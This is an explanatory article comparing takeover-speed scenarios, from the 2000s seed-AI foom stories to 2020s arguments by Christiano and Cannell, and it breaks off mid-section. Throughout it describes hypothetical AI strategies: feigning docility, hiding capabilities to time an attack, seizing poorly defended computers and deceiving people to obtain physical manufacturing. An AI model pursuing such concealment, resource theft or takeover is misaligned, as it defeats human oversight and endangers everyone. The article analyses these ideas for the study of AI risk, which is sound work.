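# How fast and how hidden an AI takeover would be: recent scenarios compared with the hours-to-days stories of the 2000s

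## What does the speed of an AI takeover refer to?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence gains control of the world and people cannot take it back. Writers who consider this a real danger have long disagreed about how fast it would happen. In the best-known stories of the 2000s, a single program goes from modest ability to overwhelming power within hours or days, too quickly for anyone to react. Many detailed scenarios from the 2020s take months or years, and the AI may spend much of that time hiding what it can do.

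Eliezer Yudkowsky has contributed to both kinds of story. With Brian and Sabine Atkins, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to the EA Forum entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky originally aimed to build a superintelligent machine himself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) recounts that he realised in 2001 that such a machine would not necessarily be friendly, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard. His co-author Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is MIRI's president, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, October 2026). MIRI has wound down most of its technical research and now concentrates on warning that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything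 like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

### The basic terms

Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" to mean AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, also describes "strong superintelligence", which has vastly more intellectual power than all of present-day humanity combined. Estimates of how long the rise to superintelligence takes depend on the definition, because AI would reach the first level sooner.

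Recursive self-improvement means an AI improving its own design, which makes it better at improving it further. Weak versions of this loop are common. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the company gets back about 0.05% of its time to put into the next improvement, which has almost no effect. The loop starts to matter at what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's work does. In the literature of the early 2000s, a "seed AI" is a first AI built to improve its own code until it is superintelligent.

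An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in ability that could follow once AI does the work of improving AI. Foom is the informal name for a very fast, local intelligence explosion, meaning one that happens within a single system or project. The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson is often called the foom debate.

The last term is decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority over everyone else to take control of the world. A project could gain it even if the intelligence explosion took a year rather than hours. In an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), two projects each need nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one starts six months ahead. The leader reaches strong superintelligence at month twelve. Its rival reaches the crossover only at month fifteen, by which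 time the leader has had three months to shut it down. A six-month lead is not unusual. In six twentieth-century technology races that Bostrom looked at, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, the runner-up trailed by one to sixty months.

### Three durations

"Fast" can describe three separate periods in a takeover. The capability rise is the time an AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. The hidden buildup is the time it spends secretly gathering resources and influence before it acts openly. The final attack runs from its first openly harmful move until humans can no longer resist.

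Bostrom's outline of a takeover separates the AI's growth in capability from its secret preparation and its open action. Human programmers do most of the early work on a seed AI, until it becomes better at AI design than they are and improves itself to strong superintelligence. In the next phase, "covert preparation", the AI conceals how far it has developed, feigns docility, gets internet access if it lacks it, and earns or steals money to buy computing power and human help. It acts in the open only when it no longer needs secrecy, perhaps with a sudden strike. Bostrom gives no figure for the length of the covert phase, but he suggests that construction projects covering the Earth's surface might take only days or weeks once they begin.

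An invented case shows how loosely the three are connected. Suppose a shipping company trains an AI called Tern to run its fleet, and Tern controls the world about ten years after it first matches a capable human being. Those ten years could go in very different ways:

| Version | Capability rise | Hidden buildup | Final attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long climb | 10 years | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| The long wait | 3 days | 10 years | 2 days |
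| The long war | 3 days | 3 weeks | 10 years |

In the long climb, engineers improve Tern a little every year, and anyone who follows the field can watch it happen. Tern then needs only a few weeks to prepare its takeover, because it already runs half the world's ports. In the long wait, Tern rewrites itself over a holiday weekend and becomes far cleverer than its owners. It has no factories or workforce, so it keeps scheduling ships while it spends a decade acquiring both through front companies. In the long war, Tern learns that a rival laboratory is about to switch on a competitor, so it attacks before it is ready. People cut cables, blow up data centres and hold out for ten years before they lose.

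Each of these takeovers lasts ten years and has two very quick parts, so "fast" and "slow" are both fair descriptions of all of them. They differ in the chance people have to respond. In the long climb, people have ten years of visible warning, which they may or may not use. In the long wait, they have just as much time but no reason to act. In the long war, they have no warning until the shooting starts, but then have a decade to fight back.

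The stretches don't have to come in a fixed order either. Bostrom puts the hidden buildup after the capability rise, whereas Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gathers resources in secret for years before it becomes superintelligent. The stretches can also overlap if an AI is still improving while it hides.

### Bostrom's classes of takeoff

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the rise in capability, and most later writers start from Bostrom's way of dividing it up. He measures takeoff from the point when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult with the information and technology available in a developed country in 2014 to the point when the machine reaches strong superintelligence.

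A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. The outcome could be settled before anyone notices anything unusual, so it depends on preparations made in advance. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which gives governments and companies some chance to respond with existing institutions and tools, but not enough time to build new ones. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to try one policy after another, train experts and negotiate treaties. Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is improbable but does not rule it out. To illustrate a fast takeoff, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, asks readers of its textbook to imagine an AI making as much progress every day as there was between the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4.

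The boundaries between the classes are slightly loose. Bostrom's first definitions leave out weeks, but a chapter later he counts weeks as fast and "many years" as slow. More importantly, the classes measure only the rise in capability. Tern's long wait and the long war are both fast takeoffs on this scale, even though in Tern's case the world carries on as normal for ten years afterwards. Bostrom's conclusion that people could do almost nothing in a fast takeoff therefore also assumes that a newly superintelligent AI could hide successfully or win quickly. He argues for that assumption separately, based on what such a system would be able to do.

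### Fast and discontinuous

People often use "sudden" and "fast" as though they meant the same thing, but a process can be quick without any jump in it. Bostrom's simple model of an intelligence explosion shows this well. He writes the rate of improvement as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" (the quality-weighted design effort going into the system) and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Until somebody says how to measure these quantities the equation is only qualitative, as he points out, but one can put in assumptions and see what follows.

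Suppose people supply a constant effort c, and the system doubles in capability every 18 months. For constant effort to give steady doubling, recalcitrance has to fall as 1/I, which makes the equation dI/dt = cI. Now let the AI contribute effort of its own, equal to its intelligence. At the crossover its contribution matches that of the people, and from there on the equation is dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the system is a thousand times more capable within 18 months. If one works out the curve month by month, it stands at only about 25 times its starting level after 17 months. The remaining fortyfold increase comes in the final month. There is no jump anywhere on this curve and no breakthrough, only the same rule applying throughout, and on Bostrom's scale it is not even a fast takeoff but a moderate one. (He adds that the rule would have to break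 down as the system neared physical limits.)

People can notice a sudden change even when AI is improving at a steady rate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal about an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes.

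Concealment can produce the same effect. In an example from the same essay, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. Its best plan is to pretend to be less able than it is for a year. Outsiders would see little change during that year and then a sudden jump, even though the AI's capability had risen smoothly.

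A real discontinuity is a step from "does not work" to "works" with nothing useful in between. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the nuclear bomb. Physicists worked towards it for years without having a slightly worse nuclear bomb along the way, so a person who looked only at results would have seen little sign of the jump coming. Yudkowsky also uses the example of a chain reaction's multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. At 0.999 the reaction dies out and at 1.001 it grows without outside help, so a tiny, smooth change in the input gives a completely different output. He thinks self-improvement may behave like that. A jump can also be small, since an AI could leap to slightly above human level and then improve slowly for twenty years.

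Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and Yudkowsky's main opponent on this question, defines takeoff speed more by the shape of the growth curve than by its length. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so this would be the most drastic economic change in history. It is still called "slow takeoff" because smaller upheavals come before the larger one. A reader who applies Bostrom's labels to this debate will picture decades, but Christiano means years. The opposite confusion is also possible, since the essay puts Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate at anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

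### Illustrations and forecasts

Christiano's claim about doubling times is a forecast. World output figures could prove it wrong, and when the essay appeared, users of the prediction site Metaculus gave it a 69% chance of being right. Takeover stories are usually illustrations rather than forecasts. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the details of his scenario, which he calls unknowable and "intended for illustration only". Yudkowsky and Soares likewise predict only the ending of theirs, and only if somebody builds superintelligence.

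They defend this distinction between path and outcome with the analogy of an ice cube in hot water. We can predict that the ice will melt without being able to calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes. The analogy describes their claim fairly, but it can't show that AI is such a case. That requires argument, and in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they base their case on the arguments of Part I rather than the details of the story.

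No detailed story can serve as a forecast of its own events. *Resources for Part II* points out that each choice in a scenario may be plausible while the whole path is very unlikely. If a story has ten independent turning points and each has a 70% chance of going as written, the chance that all ten do is under 3%. The same applies to the story's timetable.

A timetable may also reflect the needs of storytelling. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they tried to write "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario", and Bostrom regards any concrete scenario as at best a lower bound on how quickly a superintelligence could get its way. So if a takeover takes years in a 2025 story and days in one from the 2000s, that is weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind about how fast a takeover could be. What writers claim outside their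 stories is better evidence.

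## How fast was the takeover in the seed-AI stories of the 2000s?

The idea behind these stories dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than itself, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good's paragraph, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, contains no estimate of how long the explosion would take. Later writers added that it would be fast. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, retells Good's idea with machines "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind".

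In "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he wrote in 1996 and last revised in 2001, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to the 18-month doubling of computing power once computers were doing the research. If researchers who run twice as fast need half the time, successive doublings take 18 months, nine months, four and a half months and so on, and infinitely many fit into three years. By 2008 he found his old question "horrifyingly naive", but he still thought that the future contains a feedback loop that the past did not.

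Yudkowsky's work on seed AI around 2001 also dealt with what such a machine would do with its abilities. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features he thought would make a machine with human-level or greater intelligence benevolent.

### "Weeks or hours"

Yudkowsky's most exact statement about speed comes from his 2008 debate with Hanson, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In the post "Recursive Self-Improvement" (1 December 2008), he wrote that at some point in the development of AI we are likely to see a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The AI would then be far cleverer than anything else around, and could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop.

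Yudkowsky expected the rise to take weeks or hours, so one lasting several weeks would have fitted his claim as well as one lasting hours. He also loosened the claim within days. On 11 December, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he listed his positions without defending them. He thought the rise probably had a top speed that people would regard as fast "if it happens at all". He added that "the core argument does not require one-week speed" and would still hold if the foom lasted two years.

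Hanson had summed up the claim as a single AI growing "within roughly a week" from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant its capability would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, which is about one every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps for the tail end of the process. He expected "some number of years" of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. Two to six orders of magnitude is about seven to twenty doublings. If those took a week, the AI's capability would double every eight to twenty-four hours, which is much slower than the rate Hanson found incredible but still far faster than any economy has grown.

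Yudkowsky favored an estimate of weeks over decades partly because computers are fast. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century, whereas a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second at best. He wrote that everything from a week to a century is "a narrow window" on that scale. This is a reason to doubt that a machine would progress at a human pace, but it doesn't support any particular duration. It also assumes that progress is limited by thinking, and later critics pointed to computing power and slow experiments instead.

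In a draft book chapter on the risks of AI, Yudkowsky (2006) cautioned that artificial intelligence "is not settled science" and that the greatest danger was people concluding too early that they understood it.

### An AI that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's mechanism begins with an ordinary programming job. Suppose somebody asks a capable AI to write a chess program. It uses what it knows about chess and programming, and is no smarter afterwards. Then somebody asks it for a better method of storing and retrieving memories. This is also a programming problem, but the AI uses such a method itself. If it finds a better one, it can add it to its own code and bring an improved memory to its next job, which could be improving another part of its own mind.

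Human beings have never closed this loop. Natural selection built the brain, brains invented science, and engineers used scientific knowledge of gravity to design bridges, but the bridges did not improve the brain's wiring. Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that humanity already improves itself, since farming fed more inventors. He answered that supporting more inventors is different from rewriting one's own source code, and that people overlook the difference because they can't see their own brain algorithms at work. He suggested that people have to look at a chimpanzee to see what different circuitry does.

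He illustrated the effect of the loop with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total return y grows in a straight line:

y = mt

where t is time and m is the yearly payment. An owner who puts each payment into more bonds earns interest on the interest, so the rate of growth depends on how much there is already:

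dy/dt = my

Here m is the rate of return, and the solution is y = e^(mt), the compound interest curve. If the bond cost $100, the spender has collected $300 after thirty years, while the other owner's $100 has grown to about $1,745.

The equation alone doesn't settle how fast an AI would improve. The time y takes to double is 23 years if m is 3% a year, but only a week if m is 10% a day. Yudkowsky gave no value for m, and he did not think anyone could really solve equations like this to describe a self-improving AI. He expected the AI's progress to include jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and he expected the loop to amplify all of them. So he made only what he called "qualitative predictions", and the main one was "AI go FOOM".

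### Fizzle or explode

The forecast of a fast rise relies more heavily on an argument from history. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection worked on brains with roughly constant force, and brains improved at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Over the last ten thousand years, brains stayed much the same while knowledge and technology grew exponentially or faster. A self-improving AI would use its technology to redesign its own mind. Yudkowsky reasoned that if progress had already accelerated under a constant designer, it was unlikely to settle into a moderate pace once the designer improved too. Either each improvement would lead to too little further improvement and the process would stop, or it would lead to more and the process would run away. Growth at a human pace would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a possibility he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

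Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that fizzled out. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can rewrite itself, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program, improved some of its own rules of thumb, and the new rules made a few more changes before the process stopped. He expected a young seed AI to stall in the same way unless its programmers kept improving it until its own improvements were large enough to set off others.

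Nobody had observed an intelligence explosion, so he looked for signs that returns don't run out before human intelligence. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times the size expected for a primate with our body, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Evolution achieved all this by blind search. He admitted that intelligent designers might run into diminishing returns where evolution had not.

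Hanson thought the loophole was large. He agreed that evolution is a stupid designer and that there must be substantial improvements to find, but he did not see why finding them should be quick. Yudkowsky pointed to the time scientists lose on red herrings and silly ideas, and claimed that correcting such flaws would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

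Even if self-improvement must either fizzle or explode, it doesn't follow that an explosion would take only weeks or hours. In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, the AI also improves itself at an accelerating rate, yet in his example the climb from the crossover takes about 18 months. The pace depends on how much each improvement contributes to further improvement and how soon, as Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows.

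On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until a twelve-inch pull raised the pile's multiplication factor k to 1.0006. The count then doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Over those 14 doublings it rose about 16,000-fold.

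The reaction was slow enough to control only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the breakdown of the fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate, "prompt" neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, but he borrows the term "prompt critical" for an AI that can reinvest its gains on short timescales, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computers, without first building new chip factories. An AI that had to wait for the factories could still be self-sustaining, but people would have much more time to react.

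By 2013 Yudkowsky had described three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle" k is below 1, because each further gain in performance needs exponentially more computing power. If w units of thinking about its own design give an AI log(w) units of improvement, reinvesting the gain hardly helps. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round gives 6.908 units, and the second and third each give 6.915. In the "intelligence combustion" k is slightly above 1. AIs gradually take over the world's intellectual work and growth speeds up everywhere, with economic upheaval but some time to respond. One system races ahead only in the "intelligence explosion", where prompt k is far above 1. Yudkowsky still defended the explosion, but he presented the size of the returns as an open problem. He wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding resources or by changing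 its algorithms.

### Hardware and insight

An AI could also gain speed without any new ideas. In "Hard Takeoff", his post of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and expects to need fifty years to make the improvements to itself that it already has in mind. It then finds weaknesses in the software on other people's machines and takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. He thought this would take only the ability to read enormous amounts of machine code, not genius. The AI might also get more computing power legally, for example by selling a service so much in demand that it could rent huge numbers of computers, use half of them to pay the bills and keep the rest for itself.

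He guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make such an AI improve itself only ten times as fast. At that rate, the fifty years of planned changes would take five, which is still much longer than "weeks or hours", so the theft alone doesn't produce the speed he predicted. But he argued that every later improvement would also run on ten thousand times as much hardware, and so be likelier to lead to others. The extra computers could push an AI past the critical point, as extra uranium does to a nuclear pile. He compared human ancestors, whose brains grew fivefold in about five million years, with an imagined AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

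He also suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of 2008, or even of 1996, though he called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". If the estimate had been right, the first programmers to find the correct design would have had far more computing power than they needed, and the AI could have used the surplus at once.

Yudkowsky expected the fastest part, "the real FOOM", to come once the AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do and could redesign every part of itself. His test for this understanding was whether it could rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. The AI might reach that stage through a cascade that began when it was much more primitive.

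On 3 December he wrote that, on this account, an AI that improved itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human should not then stop. Programmers also should not be able to push an AI smoothly up to human level and then slightly beyond it without an explosion following. He allowed that they might smoothly get an AI as far as an average human if it had no insight into its own workings, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree.

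### From software to the physical world

A program that became superintelligent over a weekend would still have no factory. Yudkowsky (2008) addressed this problem in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He thought people underrate intelligence because they picture a clever professor, and then object that cleverness is no match for guns or money. He replied that guns and money are themselves products of intelligence. Early humans had no remarkable teeth or claws, and nothing about them suggested that they would one day drive tanks.

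In his example of how an AI might get physical power, the AI learns to design proteins for particular jobs, orders biological molecules over the internet from commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks somebody to get their help. The molecules are a first step towards molecular manufacturing, in which molecular-scale machines can build other things, including better machines.

He estimated that this would take "imaginably, on the order of a week", starting when the AI could first solve the protein folding problem, that is, predict what shape a protein will take. Some laboratories already advertised a 72-hour turnaround, so the AI would spend more than 40% of the week waiting for a single order. The estimate also assumes that the AI's designs work almost at once, since a few failed batches would stretch the week into a month.

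During the debate, Hanson asked how an AI could build the equipment it needed without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky thought that a socially skilled AI could easily find excuses or bribes, and that an order for proteins need not alarm anyone. Hanson thought this assumed an extreme degree of intelligence, because a "week-old box" that had done nothing visible beyond ordering a few proteins by mail would have to know enough to build a small manufacturing industry more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

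### Hanson's objection

Most critics disputed that the rise would be fast, but Hanson, as Yudkowsky noted, disputed that it would be local. Though his own model of an economy with machine intelligence had world output doubling every month to every year, he doubted that one project could grow while everybody else stood still.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team went on to produce the mouse, a working hypertext system and video conferencing, and showed them to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco in 1968. Engelbart understood unusually early, and in unusual detail, which tools would matter. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without ever coming close to displacing anyone. Hanson argued that useful tools need "thousands of small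 insights" rather than one key idea, and that these insights usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools. He thought the same was true of minds. In a later post he compared them to cities, which work well because people get a great many details right, and which no one improves by discovering a grand theory of cities.

If he was right, no project gets a week's lead over the others. Many firms find the small improvements, and their ideas leak to other firms or are sold to them. The economy as a whole may grow very fast, but a single AI that tried to take over would face rivals nearly as capable as itself.

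Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools weren't recursive enough, because they helped his staff work but didn't change their brains. He also doubted that AIs could trade skills the way firms trade parts. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own concept of it, and neither can use the other's thoughts directly unless somebody designs a common language for them. Sharing thoughts is even harder if the AIs have different architectures. In 2008 nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI system, and he expected each AI to keep doing its own learning.

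He also did not think that a crowd of lesser minds adds up to a great one. In his view, four chimpanzees do not make a human being, and a thousand scientists who read one another's papers are no match for one scientist who holds all the papers in mind. He doubted, too, that anyone could build an AI able to replace a human in biological research and nothing else, which would be like an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

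Hanson distrusted Yudkowsky's method as much as his conclusion. He wrote that it is easy to invent new concepts for the distant future, so people should first show that a concept works on things they know well. Yudkowsky asked how anybody could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before it happened. Hanson conceded that an imaginary observer might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. A theory like Yudkowsky's could therefore be true without a track record, but that is no reason to think it is true. In 2008 neither man could point to an AI that could do its own research.

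### The three durations

Yudkowsky's usual version and the two-year version that he also accepted come out as follows.

| Duration | Usual version | Two-year version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rise | Hours to weeks | Two years |
| Hidden buildup | About a week | Up to two years, overlapping with the rise |
| Final attack | No separate figure; by implication very short | No separate figure; by implication very short |

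Before this, programmers spend years on ordinary research to bring the AI up to the critical point. The week of hidden buildup comes from the chapter on global risk and covers only the route through the laboratories. The figure for the final attack is my reading of the stories' logic, not Yudkowsky's own. An AI that already has better factories than the rest of the world has little left to gain by fighting.

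Hanson pointed out that people would have a real chance to interfere in the two-year version, because if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

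## What are the arguments against a rise to superhuman ability within days?

In the seed-AI stories, a program improves itself by editing its own code, and each edit takes effect as soon as the program restarts. The AI systems of the 2020s don't improve that way, and the most concrete objections to a rise to superhuman ability within days start from this difference.

### From code to training runs

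A modern language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program only specifies how to combine the numbers. The system's abilities, from translating French to debugging software, depend on the values of the weights. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets those values by adjusting billions of weights a little at a time as it works through enormous quantities of text and other data.

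An AI of this kind would gain little by rewriting its program overnight. If it found a better learning method, it would have to train a successor with that method, and a large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It would also have to test its ideas before committing the chips to one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

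The engineer Jacob Cannell criticized the older picture in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). In his summary, the story begins when a team discovers the hidden keys to intelligence. Cannell argued that no such keys exist, that a simple, flexible learning method is enough, and that the resulting ability is roughly proportional to the computing power used in training.

Some improvements need no new training run. Like engineers, an AI could make an existing model run faster on the same chips, but such gains run out. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can more than double its speed. Improving one part of the work also helps less and less while the other parts stay the same. If training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and an AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a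 "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI also improves the other step.

The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 story already stole computers, and in his 2021 sketch the AI also runs its experiments on the stolen chips. In the sketch, a company has an AI improve itself, likes the result and gives it ten times as much computing time. The next version then secretly keeps improving itself elsewhere on the internet until it is superintelligent. Yudkowsky offered this as one of several possibilities.

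### Christiano's case for a gradual rise

The best-known argument against a sudden rise is in Christiano's 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". He argued that before anybody builds a very good version of something, somebody usually builds a worse version that is already useful. An AI that is excellent at improving AI will therefore come after one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre one will already have sped up research, made money for its owners and attracted competitors, so the excellent one will arrive in a world that AI has already changed. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, but he doubts it would begin without this earlier period of faster progress.

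Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2021. Christiano claimed that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress will at first continue at the pace human researchers had already reached. If so, the first steps after the handover take months rather than hours. Still, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

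Yudkowsky agreed that a worse version usually comes first but, as with the nuclear bomb, saw no guarantee that it comes years earlier or has any noticeable effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but they didn't have an earlier aeroplane that flew 80% more slowly. He suggested that the mediocre self-improver might arrive a month, or perhaps an hour, before the excellent one. He based the month on the roughly 10,000 years people took to go from crude improvements in their mental tools to building AI, which is a very short time by evolutionary standards. Converting those years to a month assumes that AI progress will shrink evolutionary time on the same scale, which is part of what Christiano disputes.

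They also disagreed about whether the economy would give any warning. Yudkowsky expected regulators and slow-moving companies to hold back useful AI, so that world output would grow as usual until the end. He has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

The evidence since then is mixed. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This is roughly what Yudkowsky expected of the economy. But measured AI capability has risen smoothly with the computing power used in training, across many orders of magnitude, as Christiano would expect. There is no sign of a jump in that record, though one could still come later.

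### Chimpanzees and Go

Yudkowsky's other main example of a jump is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees. The earlier increase made chimpanzees somewhat cleverer than monkeys, but the later one led to mathematics and spaceships. If evolution could produce so much extra ability with a design so close to the chimpanzee's, he argued, AI researchers might do the same by accident.

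Christiano answered that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, and left easy improvements in other abilities, such as science and technology, unused. AI companies want useful systems and will take easy improvements as soon as they find them. The essay on their debate compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When the firm opens one, sales leap from nothing to millions, but few firms that care about profit would go years without one.

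Yudkowsky replied that evolution's aims don't matter, because humans exist, so a design that generalises that widely is possible and somebody may find it. This is a fair reason to take a jump seriously, but it doesn't show that the jump would take days. Seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. If one crudely scales the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the history of AI since 1955, those seven million years correspond to about one year.

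In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky read this as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson, because the program had not needed the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries. By 2021 he thought events were favouring his side even more than he had expected.

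AlphaGo Zero, though, improved by running a learning method that its programmers wrote, not by redesigning itself. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, also points out that this kind of learning takes a lot of practice. AlphaZero, the program's successor, trained on 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than any human expert plays in a lifetime. He argues that Go is simple enough for a small, fast neural network to learn nearly everything about it, whereas bigger networks keep getting better at predicting the real world. One commenter objected that AI had also beaten people at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game. But a computer can play Dota 2 against itself thousands of times, and nobody can do that with biology or politics.

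### How much computing power could an AI get in a week?

Cannell considers a rise within days possible but unlikely. In trying to quantify this, he assumed that each round of self-improvement requires a new training run, so the supply of chips limits how many rounds can fit into a week.

A high-end chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million of them. An AI that controlled every one could perform about 10^26 operations a day, or 6 × 10^26 a week. He estimated from the size and speed of the human brain that training an AI to human level takes between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and he assumed that each further level of ability takes ten times as much as the last. A week of all the world's computing is therefore not enough for one further level if human level takes 10^26 operations, but it is enough for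 nearly three if human level takes only 10^24.

The faster result also requires the AI to get hold of most of the world's chips. Cannell guessed that only about 10% of them were available to rent, and that renting them all would cost more than $20 million a day. The AI would have to train efficiently on machines scattered across the globe, or each round would take 10 to 100 times as long.

Cannell's figures for the number of chips are out of date. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If it has grown at that rate since Cannell wrote, it is now fifty to sixty times larger, and a week of it would be enough for about two and a half levels even on his highest estimate of the computing needed for human-level training. An AI that controlled a hundredth of the chips would still get about half a level. Computing power is therefore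 less of a limit than when Cannell wrote, and he had named faster growth in it as one of the things that would make a foom more plausible.

The argument depends even more on the assumption that each level needs ten times as much computing power as the last. A better learning method could reach the next level with the same computing power, or less. Cannell doubts that a method many times better remains to be found. He notes that similar neural circuits evolved in several distant lineages, and that video game programmers have usually needed only a few years to get the most out of each new generation of hardware. He also argues that the brain is already close to the practical limit of energy efficiency for computing.

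His critics attacked the brain argument in particular. DaemonicSigil disputed it in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). One reader observed that the brain's efficiency hardly matters, since a superintelligence could use a brain the size of a factory and the output of a power plant. This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't greatly exceed human ability, but it doesn't help an AI that has only a week, because factories and power plants take much longer to build.

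Another reader thought that software alone might make AI about a hundred times more capable in six to twelve months. People and AI systems would build the first few generations together, and each generation would take a few months. That would be much faster than today's progress but very different from the rise in the stories of the 2000s.

### The arithmetic of a research feedback loop

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to follow. Software efficiency is the amount an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

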